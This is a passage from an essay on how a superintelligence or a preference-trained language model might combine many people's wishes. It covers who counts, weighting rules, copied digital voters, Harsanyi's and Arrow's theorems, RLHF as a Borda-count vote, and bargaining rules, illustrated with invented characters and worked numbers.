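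It is also unclear what a squirrel's extrapolated volition would be. Moret points out that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, and that the machine would improve only its model of the squirrel, not the squirrel itself. But people can at least follow an explanation of some of their extrapolated wishes. A squirrel could never recognise the result as its own, so the extrapolation would always be what Yudkowsky calls long distance, and the designers would have to supply most of the content from their own assumptions.

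Moret doubts that anyone should attempt his proposal in practice. A system designed to value digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to detect that they were suffering. A programming error might reverse the goal, so that the system maximised the opposite of what every sentient being wants. And if powerful people preferred a humans-only system, a campaign to include all sentient beings could provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. Someone who shares his fear of vast suffering could forbid the system to cause it, without giving animals a say in the system's goals. That would write a moral rule into the system, which CEV is meant to avoid, but it might be easier to get right.

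The case for counting digital minds resembles the case for counting animals, though some digital minds might be able to make the case themselves. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever material they run on and however they came to exist. Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg, in Bowman's collection, are more cautious about including AIs as members of a democracy. They would require an AI to be capable of both acting as an agent and having interests that matter morally, and they are unsure whether any AI ever will be.

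Arbital raises a worry similar to Moret's under the label "selfish bastards". It considers a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily own artificial people as slaves. Its remedy is to let those who contributed to the project approve or reject the result, which would help the artificial people only if the contributors cared about them.

### Four ways to set the weights

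Suppose Marek wants to build a launch site next to Ines's house. Ines would lose her home, Marek would be somewhat better off, and Ruth is mildly in favour because she could use the new road. Marek owns most of the money and machines. The table gives invented but plausible weights under four rules. For simplicity, it leaves out the site's effects on later generations.

| Rule | Ines | Marek | Ruth | People born later |
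|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each living person | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Weight by present power | 20% | 70% | 10% | 0% |
| Weight by how much is at stake | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Half reserved for those born later | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

If the larger total wins, Marek gets his launch site under the first two rules and Ines keeps her house under the third. Under the last rule, the result depends on whoever casts the reserved half.

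#### Equal weights

A commenter under the Arbital article denies that equal weight, though it seems the obvious choice, stands out clearly enough to end the argument. A rich person could propose weighting people by their current influence, and a parent of many children could propose counting future generations. According to Yudkowsky, being fair to everyone helps prevent a fight over the system. The commenter replies that the natural way to prevent one is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start it. With about eight billion people alive, equal weights would give each person one eight-billionth of the total. This would massively reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and the project needs many of them to cooperate.

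The commenter accepts that a superintelligence would make everyone so rich that people who want happy, normal lives wouldn't mind equal weights. A researcher who wants good health and time with her grandchildren could have both. But many people also care what happens in the wider world, and however rich they are, Marek can't settle all the stars while Ines keeps them untouched. Powerful people with large ambitions for the world therefore have the most reason to refuse equal weights, and they may be overrepresented among people who build superintelligence.

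Shulman and Bostrom similarly criticize methods that give every agent an "equal say" based only on the structure of its preferences. Powerful parties with good alternatives may not accept such a method as a basis for cooperation, and it might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person.

#### Weight by power

*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) argues that compromises reflect the balance of power, whether or not we like it. In its example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means eliminating most of the habitats. Both are racing to build the first powerful AI. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so with even odds each expects 50 from fighting.

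Both sides can do better than that with a deal. The welfarists could remove 60% of the suffering wild animals, choosing the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on. Each side would then get about 60 for certain.

Suppose the ecologists have a 70% chance of winning and the welfarists 30%. Fighting is then worth 70 to the ecologists and 30 to the welfarists, and neither will accept a deal worth less. Tomasik illustrates the possible deals with a curve on which the ecologists' score is 100 − w²/100, where w is the welfarists' score. He then uses a rule from John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. Applying his method to these odds gives the following results.

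| Welfarists get | Ecologists get | Welfarists' gain | Ecologists' gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 35 | 87.8 | 5 | 17.8 | 89 |
| 40 | 84 | 10 | 14 | 140 |
| 43.2 | 81.3 | 13.2 | 11.3 | 150 |
| 45 | 79.8 | 15 | 9.8 | 146 |
| 50 | 75 | 20 | 5 | 100 |

The welfarists get about 43 and the ecologists about 81. At even odds, the same method gives them about 61 and 63. The welfarists lose 18 points because their chance of winning fell by 20 percentage points, much as Ines lost out when Marek got ahead with his machine. Tomasik admits that this amounts to "might makes right". A person can value every creature equally and still get little of what she wants if her side is weak.

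In his account, power isn't the only thing that determines what each side gets. He imagines one AI that wants to make staples and another that wants to make paperclips. If a staple can hold a paperclip inside it, the staple-maker can offer to put paperclips in its staples in exchange for more than its power alone would get it. Deals can fail when the two sides disagree about their chances or when one side prefers to gamble. Suppose the value of a vast brain grows with the square of its size. Half the universe's matter would then produce only a quarter of the value, so someone who wants to build such a brain would prefer a 50% chance of getting all the matter to a guarantee of half. Even a good deal is worth little if nobody can enforce it once one side controls everything.

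Power isn't the right basis for weights, even though Tomasik makes a good case that it limits what people will agree to. Babies, animals and people not yet born can't win a fight, so they would get only what somebody powerful wanted for them. Shulman and Bostrom similarly object that bargaining weights give no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of bargaining power. The weights would also depend on when the deal was made. Tomasik thinks concern for wild animals may grow a lot, and advises people who share it not to settle too early for too little.

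#### Weight by what is at stake

*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) starts from the principle that a person should have a say in a decision if and only if it affects her interests. It argues that her weight should be proportional to how much the decision affects her compared with everyone else. In the paper's example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to one person, who supports it, and very slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals lose two to one, so nobody gets what they care about most. All three pass if votes are weighted proportionally. Angell and Huseby justify proportional weighting by the value of autonomy, because people should control their own lives as far as possible.

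Angell and Huseby compare their rule with two others. Goodin and Tanasoca would give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them, taking into account how powerful each voter's country is. Suppose a French voter and a Swedish voter both fall in love with Australians and want a say in Australian border rules. Under this scheme, the French voter should have less say than the Swedish voter because France already gives him more power over the world, although he has as much at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give extra weight to people who have less than justice entitles them to. Angell and Huseby object that a disadvantaged person might use this extra weight to vote for policies that make him worse off, and that the weighting imposes one theory of justice before anyone has voted on it.

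The rich own more things that a decision can affect, so stake-based weights might favour them. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake doesn't necessarily mean having a strong interest. On their view, a few poor people who would lose a place central to their way of life might outweigh a billionaire who would lose an investment. They accept that some rich people would still have more influence overall than some poor people.

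A superintelligence would have to decide what counts as being affected. Angell and Huseby mostly leave this open, though they would exclude interests in harming others. Ruth cares deeply about whether strangers keep her religion's law. If caring is enough to give her a stake, she gets a say in everyone's life, and the most fanatical people get the largest say. If only effects on a person's own life count, Ines gets no say about stars she will never visit. Weighting each person's say by their stake also requires comparing the strength of different people's interests, which brings back the problem of finding a common unit.

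#### Shares for people born later

Reserving influence for later generations would protect them from decisions made before they could object, but if the reserve is fixed, each newcomer's share shrinks as more people are born. Suppose the roughly eight billion people alive today keep half the influence and reserve the other half. If eight billion more people are born, each gets as much as a living person, but if eight trillion are born, each gets a thousandth as much. The designers could instead promise every newcomer the same weight as the living, but population growth would then reduce the share of earlier people. With eight trillion newcomers, the combined share of people alive today would fall to about 0.1%.

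Either way, somebody has to decide what happens to the reserved part in the meantime. Ines would again want to keep options open, while Marek would say that most of the heirs will never exist unless somebody settles other star systems.

### Votes that people can copy

All these rules become harder to apply when someone can create a new voter by copying a file. Suppose a town of 1,000 people votes by 600 to 400 against Marek's launch site. One of his supporters, who lives as software on a computer, makes 201 copies of herself before a second vote. The site now wins by 601 to 600, although nobody has changed their mind. If a single digital mind and all its copies each made one new copy every month, they would outnumber all living humans after 33 months. *Ideas wanted*, a forum post, asked whether democracy could or should survive in a world of "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's term for human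 minds running as software.

Shulman and Bostrom explain that such growth could be fast because copying software takes little time, and people can keep building computers for as long as the minds running on them earn enough to pay for the hardware. Digital minds may also cost much less to support than humans. In one illustration, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. These minds could also think thousands of times faster than humans, and a newer edition could replace any of them immediately, so most of the electorate might change between one vote and the next.

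Weighting by stakes makes the problem of copying worse. Each copy has its own life to lose, and a mind that lives a thousand subjective years in one calendar year might claim a thousand times the stake of a human. Weighting by power doesn't reward copying directly, but someone who owns a million hard-working copies will probably become powerful. A fixed reserve for later arrivals works better, because the copies have to share it and can't reduce the share of people already alive. But children born later would have to share the reserve with the copies.

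Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of minds. Regulation would have to cover what happens on privately owned computers, since people could secretly create minds there. They suggest protecting privacy with a digital inspector that could examine a machine, report whether it had found a crime, and then forget everything else it saw.

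They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. The copies would keep the same moral status as similar minds with full political rights. This is hard on a copy, which didn't choose how it came to exist, but without such a rule the person who broke the law would keep the votes. They also suggest favoring the creation of minds whose wishes don't strongly conflict with those of the existing population.

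The voting rule could be changed so that all copies of a person share a single vote. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related AIs might share rights and responsibilities in other areas, such as intellectual property. Sharing a vote would stop the trick in Marek's town, and it seems fair on the day of the copying. But after fifty years of separate lives, two copies might disagree as much as siblings do, and each would have good reason to want her own vote. Vote-sharing also wouldn't cover newly created minds that aren't copies of anyone, so the designers would still need rules about who may create minds.

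*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, a forum reply, supports listing such proposals but criticizes some of them as too conservative and too anthropomorphic. It compares the list to updating the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for a world in which the Declaration's basic concepts no longer apply. For example, "one person, one vote" doesn't help if nobody can say how many people a thousand slightly different copies of a digital mind are.

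A list limited to humans alive on a particular date prevents anyone from adding to it by copying themselves later. But any digital mind created after that date would depend entirely on the goodwill of the people on the list. Moret's proposal gives such a mind a say as soon as it exists, which also gives anyone who owns enough computers a way to gain votes by creating digital minds.

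## Adding up wishes and putting them to a vote

Once the designers know who counts and with what weight, they still need a rule for combining people's wishes. They could add up numbers for how strongly each person wants each outcome, or use only how people rank the outcomes, as most elections do.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state it for an AI system that acts for many people. It needs four assumptions:

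- each person's preferences, including those between gambles, are consistent enough for a utility function to represent them
- the same is true of the system's preferences
- if everyone prefers one outcome or gamble to another, so does the system
- everyone agrees on how likely each result of an action is

If all four hold, the system's utility function must be a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions:

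U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁(x) is the number the first person gives it, and w₁ is her weight, which is the same for every outcome.

These mild assumptions leave only a sum, and an example shows how one other rule fails. Suppose the system scores each outcome by how well the worst-off person does. Leaving every star untouched is worth 10 to Ines and 0 to Marek, settling everything is worth 0 to Ines and 10 to Marek, and a badly planned split is worth 4 to each. The system scores these outcomes 0, 0 and 4. Suppose the system can also toss a coin to choose between the first two. Ines and Marek each expect 5 from the toss, so both prefer it to the split. But under the second assumption, the system values a gamble at the average score of its possible results, which here is 0, so it picks the split against both their wishes. A system that added their values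 would pick the toss, which scores 10 to the split's 8. Someone who cares about equality may still prefer the split, because the toss is certain to leave one person with nothing, but they then have to give up one of the assumptions.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A system that gives Marek a weight of 1 and everyone else 0 satisfies all four assumptions, because Marek prefers anything that everyone prefers. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined someone choosing between outcomes without knowing which person she will be. If she gives herself an equal chance of being each of them and has no special fear of risk, she will pick the outcome with the highest average utility. But she can only take an average if everyone's utility is measured in the same unit.

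Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the first assumption too. A person may be unable to rank two careers or ways of life and still not consider them equal, and giving each option a single number can't represent that. They also point out that the result depends on which preferences are added up. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up enjoyment favours building it, but the same users might oppose it once they considered the law and the writers. Ruth's wish that strangers keep her religion's law would count in a sum of overall views but not in a sum of welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people negotiate standards that everyone can accept than maximise any total.

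### Putting everyone on one scale

Normalisation gives people's utility functions a common unit by rescaling each one so that some statistic is the same for everyone. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the philosophers Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord compare several such statistics. They mostly discuss one person unsure which moral theory is right, but expect the same arguments to bear on comparisons between people.

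They favour equalising the variance, which is the average squared distance of a person's numbers from their mean. They do this by stretching or shrinking each person's numbers until the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1. The aim is to give everyone an "equal say". Someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on which option has the highest total, so a person's influence can be measured by how far they are from indifference. With two options, each utility function is a point on a graph, and the indifferent ones lie on the diagonal line where the two numbers are equal. Points equally far from that line have the same standard deviation, and the same holds for any finite number of options.

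Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose one voter's weight goes up by a tiny amount before anyone knows what the other voters want. She becomes slightly more likely to change the result, and when she does, she gains by her own standards. Only variance normalisation makes that expected gain the same for everyone.

Thomas Cederborg, who has written on what goals a superintelligence should have, objects that equalising variance gives far too much power to some people. Suppose there are N options, and Bob gives one of them a 1 and all the others a 0. His mean is 1/N and his standard deviation is √(N − 1)/N. Dividing by that standard deviation puts his favourite N/√(N − 1) above the rest, which is almost exactly √N. Most people aren't like Bob. Someone who likes half the options equally and dislikes the other half equally has normalised scores of +1 and −1, a gap of 2. With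 a million options, Bob's gap is 1,000. If 499 people like her all dislike Bob's favourite, choosing it over an option they all like loses them 998 in total but gains Bob 1,000, so the system chooses Bob's favourite.

Other scalings treat Bob very differently. The table shows the gap between a person's liked and disliked options when there are a million options in total. It also includes Dana, who is equally happy with every option except one, which she hates. The figures are rounded.

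| What the scaling makes equal | Bob | Half-and-half person | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best minus average | 1 | 2 | 1,000,000 |
| Average minus worst | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Variance | 1,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Average difference between two options | 500,000 | 2 | 500,000 |
| Average distance from the median | 1,000,000 | 2 | 1,000,000 |

Only the first two avoid the objection. *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents both as ways of putting utility functions on one scale. Equalising the distance from average to best reduces Bob's influence, but it lets Dana outvote half a million people to block the one thing she hates. One might welcome this if she hates a massacre, but perhaps not if she hates a particular mosque or the idea of Marek ever leaving Earth.

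Range normalisation treats Bob and Dana alike, but it puts people whose wants come in many degrees at a disadvantage. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a view that absolutely forbids lying. On the utilitarian view, outcomes run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the strict view as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the strict view were only one in a hundred million. The same would happen with people in place of theories. If Ruth sorts every outcome into permitted and forbidden, she would put her full weight behind every ruling, while someone who can imagine both paradise and hell would have almost no weight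 left for ordinary questions.

In exchange for his power, Bob has no influence over which of the other 999,999 options wins. If a system made many small decisions with a handful of options each, his favourite would rarely be among them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to normalise over all the decisions a person might face, which makes the method look fairer on average. But a superintelligence that chooses the whole future at once has every option available, including Bob's. People would also have a reason to pretend to be like Bob. An ordinary person who would be happy with half the possible futures could claim to care about only one, and her gap would rise from 2 to 1,000.

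The result also depends on how the designers count options. Suppose they describe Bob's favourite future in more detail than the rest and list it as a thousand slightly different futures, all of which he likes. His gap then falls from 1,000 to about 32, although his wishes haven't changed.

### Rankings and majorities

Voting by ranking avoids the need for a common unit, but it has a limit that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. Suppose there are at least three options and the voters may rank them in any order. Arrow looked for a rule that always turns their rankings into one consistent ranking of all the options, with the following properties:

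- if everyone ranks one option above another, so does the rule
- the rule's ranking of two options depends only on how voters rank those two
- no single voter always gets her way regardless of the others

He proved that no such rule exists. Adler's Unanimity Rule satisfies similar conditions only because it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Adding utilities avoids the theorem by using the strength of people's preferences, which rankings leave out.

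Majority voting shows the source of the problem. Suppose the options are to leave the stars untouched, settle them, or settle them under Ruth's religious law.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Untouched | Religious law | Settled |
| Marek | Settled | Untouched | Religious law |
| Ruth | Religious law | Settled | Untouched |

Ines and Marek prefer untouched stars to religious law. Ines and Ruth prefer religious law to ordinary settlement. Marek and Ruth prefer ordinary settlement to untouched stars. So each option loses to another by two votes to one, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. If they vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, whoever sets the order decides the result. Ines, who ranks untouched stars first, would start with religious law against ordinary settlement. Religious law would win and then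 lose to untouched stars.

Sometimes one option beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote. The Condorcet criterion, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician, requires a voting rule to choose that option whenever it exists. This gives a united majority everything it wants. Suppose 51% of people rank first a plan that gives them all the stars and the other 49% nothing. The plan beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion must choose it, even if the 51% would have been almost as happy to share, because a ranking doesn't show how much anyone cares. If each of the 51% gains one point from the plan and each of the others loses five, then for every hundred people the gains come to 51 and the losses to 245. Adding up the points would reject the plan, provided that everyone's points were comparable and honest.

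Majorities today usually can't go this far. Constitutions protect some rights from ordinary votes, and courts enforce them. Majorities also break up, so people who vote to rob the minority this year may find themselves in it after the next election. If robbed, a minority of 49% can hurt the majority by striking, refusing to pay taxes, emigrating or fighting. And the police and soldiers who would have to carry out the robbery may refuse.

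A superintelligence that carried out the results of votes would weaken nearly all of these limits. It wouldn't need the minority's work or taxes, and it could enforce a decision without relying on people who might refuse orders. It might also make a single vote permanent. When people divide something by majority vote, no division is safe, because a new majority can always form around a plan that gives its members more. Marek and Ines might agree to take half the stars each, and then Ruth could offer Marek 60% if he voted with her instead. In ordinary politics, this instability gives the losers another chance, but if the first vote is permanent, whoever happens to be in the majority that day keeps everything.

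The designers could write constitutional limits into the system, but somebody would have to choose them before the first vote. They could require 67% instead of 51%, but a united 67% could still rob the other 33%. Requiring near-unanimity would make it hard to rob anyone, but it would make other decisions almost as hard to reach. Letting one randomly chosen voter decide would give the 49% a real chance of winning, but the outcome might suit only that voter.

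### Preference training as a voting rule

Developers of language models already combine many people's wishes, often without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that RLHF was designed for learning from one person, but developers almost always use it with choices from many. The raters are the voters here, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) describes them as a small group of non-experts.

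When raters disagree, their preferences still have to be combined into a single score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that, under ideal conditions, the usual method ranks answers by the Borda count, an old voting rule that gives points by position. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, her second gets one and her last gets none. An option's total shows how often voters would prefer it to an alternative picked at random.

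The usual method assumes that the chance of a random rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as closely as possible. At the best fit, each answer's predicted rate of beating a random alternative equals the rate at which raters preferred it. Raising an answer's score always raises its predicted rate, so answers that beat random alternatives more often must have higher scores, which puts the answers in Borda order. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models estimate most scores from scattered examples, so they only approximate Borda order. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

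The Borda count doesn't meet the Condorcet criterion. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though most of them put blue first. The paper calls this counterintuitive, but it isn't obviously wrong, since nobody put red last and two people put blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours answers that nearly everyone can accept over answers that some people love and others hate. Critics have traditionally complained that this favours bland answers.

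So Borda gives a minority some protection from a united majority, but only while the majority votes honestly. If the three blue voters falsely rank green above red, blue still gets 6 points and wins, because green gets 5 and red drops to 4. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this kind of strategic labelling among the failures to expect from RLHF.

Many developers also simplify the data before training by recording only which answer most raters preferred. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so the simplification changes the winner to blue. Copeland's rule always chooses an option that beats every other one head-to-head, so a united 51% gets its way again.

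The last stage of training can make a small majority look like a consensus. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The predicted result is a model that becomes direct and serves the 40% badly. How often it is direct depends on how strongly the developer trains it towards high scores. In the formula that Halpern and colleagues use, training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 1.5 to the power β, where β is that strength. If the model starts out equally likely to give either kind of answer, it ends up direct 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters, and 98% of the time when β is 10.

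The paper adds that someone may be in the minority on formality, detail and style all at once. Most people would be in the minority on something. If opinion splits 60 to 40 on each and the splits are unrelated, only about 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

Even so, the method doesn't reliably serve majorities, because Borda is sensitive to near-copies, and language models produce plenty of them. Suppose 100 raters compare a direct answer with a cautious one, and 60 prefer the direct answer. If the model adds a slightly clumsier paraphrase of the cautious answer, the 60 rank the direct answer first, the cautious one second and the paraphrase third. The other 40 rank the cautious answer first, the paraphrase second and the direct answer last. With two points for each first place and one for each second, the direct answer gets 120 points and the cautious one gets 140. The minority's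 favourite now wins because the model happened to write it twice, so the result depends, as with Bob's favourite future, on how many times the same thing is counted.

There is less evidence about how much real minorities lose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* predicts that training will smooth away rare, important preferences, but the prediction comes from voting theory. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* cites earlier studies in which models predicted the majority's preferences well but systematically got the minority's wrong. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that majority-vote labels can under-represent some social groups.

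*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive speech, and its results suggest that majority labels make models overconfident about the posts that divide people. But each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one split could mean that one of them misread it. The study covers one dataset and one family of models, and it presents the extension to RLHF as an untested hypothesis. The mathematical link between preference training and voting is solid under ideal conditions, but the harm to minorities, though plausible, has been poorly measured.

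Developers could use other rules. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that the standard model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements from voting theory, and designed replacements that meet more of them. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, created training formulas that correspond to several classical voting rules, so developers can choose a rule deliberately. Because of Arrow's theorem, any ranking rule they choose will lack some property that people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that for judgments about harm, developers could rely on the people most exposed to it, or even on whoever objects most strongly. This may help when most raters don't notice an insult aimed at somebody else. Learning each user's preferences separately would avoid voting on questions of style, since a chatbot can be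 blunt with one person and cautious with another, but it can't resolve disagreements over a shared outcome, such as whether to leave the stars untouched, as Ines wants, or settle them, as Marek wants.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's fourth assumption, that everyone agrees on the probabilities, is the least realistic for people who disagree about religion, politics and technology. Critch's result on shifting weights shows what happens when that assumption fails. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the result with a cake. Two people, here Ines and Marek, own a robot that will either share the cake equally or give it all to one of them. Each values no cake at 0, half at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Ines is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Marek is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

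Sharing gives each of them 20. But they could agree that Ines gets the whole cake if it is red and Marek gets it if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the bet. No fixed weights will make the robot carry out the bet. If Ines has weight r and Marek has 1 − r, giving her the cake scores 30r, giving it to him scores 30(1 − r), and sharing scores 20. Whatever the colour, sharing scores highest when r is between 1/3 and 2/3, Ines gets the cake when r is above 2/3, and Marek gets it when r is below 1/3. Even breaking ties by colour at 1/3 or 2/3 doesn't give both of them 27.

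Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal policy has to do two things. When it estimates how good an action is for someone, it uses that person's own beliefs. It also multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability that she gave to what the machine then observed:

priority = starting weight × probability she gave to the observations

Suppose Ines and Marek start with weights of 1 to 1 and the cake turns out to be red. Ines gave this a probability of 0.9 and Marek gave it 0.1, so their weights are now 9 to 1. Giving Ines the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and sharing it scores 20, so she gets all of it. If they had agreed on the probability, both weights would have changed by the same factor and the ratio would have stayed at 1 to 1. The rule would then be Harsanyi's weighted sum.

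The ratio grows quickly. If there are ten cakes, Ines and Marek each keep their original forecast for every cake, and all ten are red, the ratio is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1. The machine would then accept a loss to Marek three billion times as large as Ines's gain, measured in the units they started with.

Before the first cake, this looks fine to Marek. He puts the chance of ten red cakes at 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so he expects to end up with nearly all the influence. Ines expects the same for herself. If Marek believes his forecast, he should accept the bet, because his utility numbers already include how much he would hate to lose. But hardly anyone has forecasts that deserve such confidence. A sensible person who saw three red cakes in a row would start to expect a fourth. Suppose Marek and Ines instead each behave as though they had already seen ten cakes, nine of them in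 the colour they predict, and update after every new one. Ten red cakes then give a ratio of about 44,000 to 1 instead of 3.5 billion to 1, but Marek still loses nearly everything. And if he had given the first red cake a probability of zero, his weight would be zero from then on.

Ines and Marek can also both be wrong. Suppose each cake is equally likely to be red or green, and neither of them revises their forecast. After ten cakes, there is about a 75% chance that one of them has at least 81 times the other's influence, and only luck decides which. They agreed to the bet because each was sure of beating the other. Their agreement is a weaker reason to carry out the bet than an agreement to cure a disease would be to cure it, because their forecasts contradict each other and at least one of them is mistaken.

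A system could avoid the bet by using one set of probabilities for everyone, such as its own. If the robot thinks both colours are equally likely, it shares the cake, because sharing produces a total of 40 and giving it all to one person produces 30. But this overrules something both owners wanted. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues cite the philosopher John Broome's conclusion that when people disagree about probabilities, a group's preferences can't both be coherent and follow unanimous wishes. Here, following the robot's probabilities seems better, because the robot has no reason to respect a unanimous wish that would disappear if either owner learned more. CEV would do something similar by giving people more facts before determining what they want, which should remove many of their disagreements about probability.

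But CEV can't do that for people who are still deciding whether to build a shared system, like the two nations in Critch's example. If both nations are confident, each expects more from a policy that settles their bets than from fixed weights, so such a policy could persuade them to share. Some people could also lose their say under this policy because of poor education or bad information. A person's right to her own house shouldn't depend on how well she predicted the weather. She might accept the bet for luxuries but refuse it for things she can't live without, and her utility function could express that refusal only by treating their loss as extremely bad.

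The theorem also assumes that Ines and Marek know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. In practice, Marek should wonder why Ines is so eager to bet. Critch and Russell hope that later methods will let people share information, perhaps in return for more weight, before they agree on a policy. They also note that such a contract works only if people stay willing to uphold it after the bets are settled. A nation whose forecasts fail will have good reason to leave, if it still can, and build its own machine.

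## Bargaining between delegates, and the power of those who want harm

A nation that can leave a shared project will compare what the project offers with what it would get alone. Maximizing a weighted sum of utilities leaves out this comparison, so it can make one member worse off than if it had never joined, as long as another gains enough. Bargaining theory takes what each member would get alone as the baseline and considers only deals that leave everyone at least that well off.

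### Two rules for choosing a deal

Many deals usually beat the baseline, so the negotiators need a rule for picking one. John Nash's rule, which Tomasik applied to the ecologists and the animal welfarists, picks the deal with the largest product of gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

Here u₁ is the number the first person gives the deal, and d₁ is the number she gives the baseline. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), a paper on ways of combining people's values, contrasts multiplying gains with adding utilities, which doesn't depend on gains over the status quo in the same way. Multiplying also removes the need for a common unit, because doubling all of Marek's numbers doubles every product, so the same deal still wins.

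Nash's rule avoids Harsanyi's conclusion by violating his assumption that the system never values a gamble above all of its possible results. In the earlier coin-toss example, leaving every star untouched or settling them all gave one person 10 and the other 0, and the toss gave each an expected 5. If failed talks are worth 0 to both, the product of their gains is 0 under either plan and 25 under the toss. Someone who thinks a fair toss is better than handing everything to Ines or to Marek won't mind giving up Harsanyi's assumption, though whoever loses the toss will want to reopen the talks.

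The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another rule in 1975. It gives each person the same fraction of the most that person could gain without pushing anybody below the baseline, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

To compare the two, suppose Ines would now be fully satisfied if only half the stars stayed untouched. Each 1% of the stars left untouched is worth 2 points to her, up to 100 points. Each 1% that people settle is worth 1 point to Marek.

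| Scores if talks fail | Stars left untouched (Nash) | Stars left untouched (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|
| Ines 0, Marek 0 | 50% | 33% |
| Ines 50, Marek 0 | 50% | 44% |
| Ines 0, Marek 60 | 20% | 20% |

In the top row, Nash's rule gives Ines everything she wants, because 100 × 50 is the largest product available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each of them 67 points, two thirds of their maximum. In the bottom row, Marek is far ahead with his own machine, so he won't accept less than 60 points. At most 40% of the stars can then stay untouched, and both rules leave 20% untouched. The rules differ on how much Ines should get when the two start from equal positions, but under either one she loses a lot when Marek's prospects without a deal improve.

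The two rules also respond differently when options are removed. If a treaty required at least 30% of the stars to stay untouched, Nash's rule would still leave 50% untouched, because the treaty removes only deals that the rule would not have selected anyway. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the untouched share would rise from 33% to 42%, because the most Marek could get would fall from 100 to 70.

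Both rules have a weakness when many people are involved. Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 1% more from a deal if it included humiliating a man they all despise. Their part of the product grows by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so Nash's rule would favor including the humiliation even if it cut the man's gain to a twenty-thousandth, and only his baseline protects him. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule protects him better, since everyone gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain, but it gives one spiteful person great power over everyone else. If one person gains only to the extent that all the others lose, equal fractions mean that everyone on Earth gets half of what they could have gained.

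### The moral parliament

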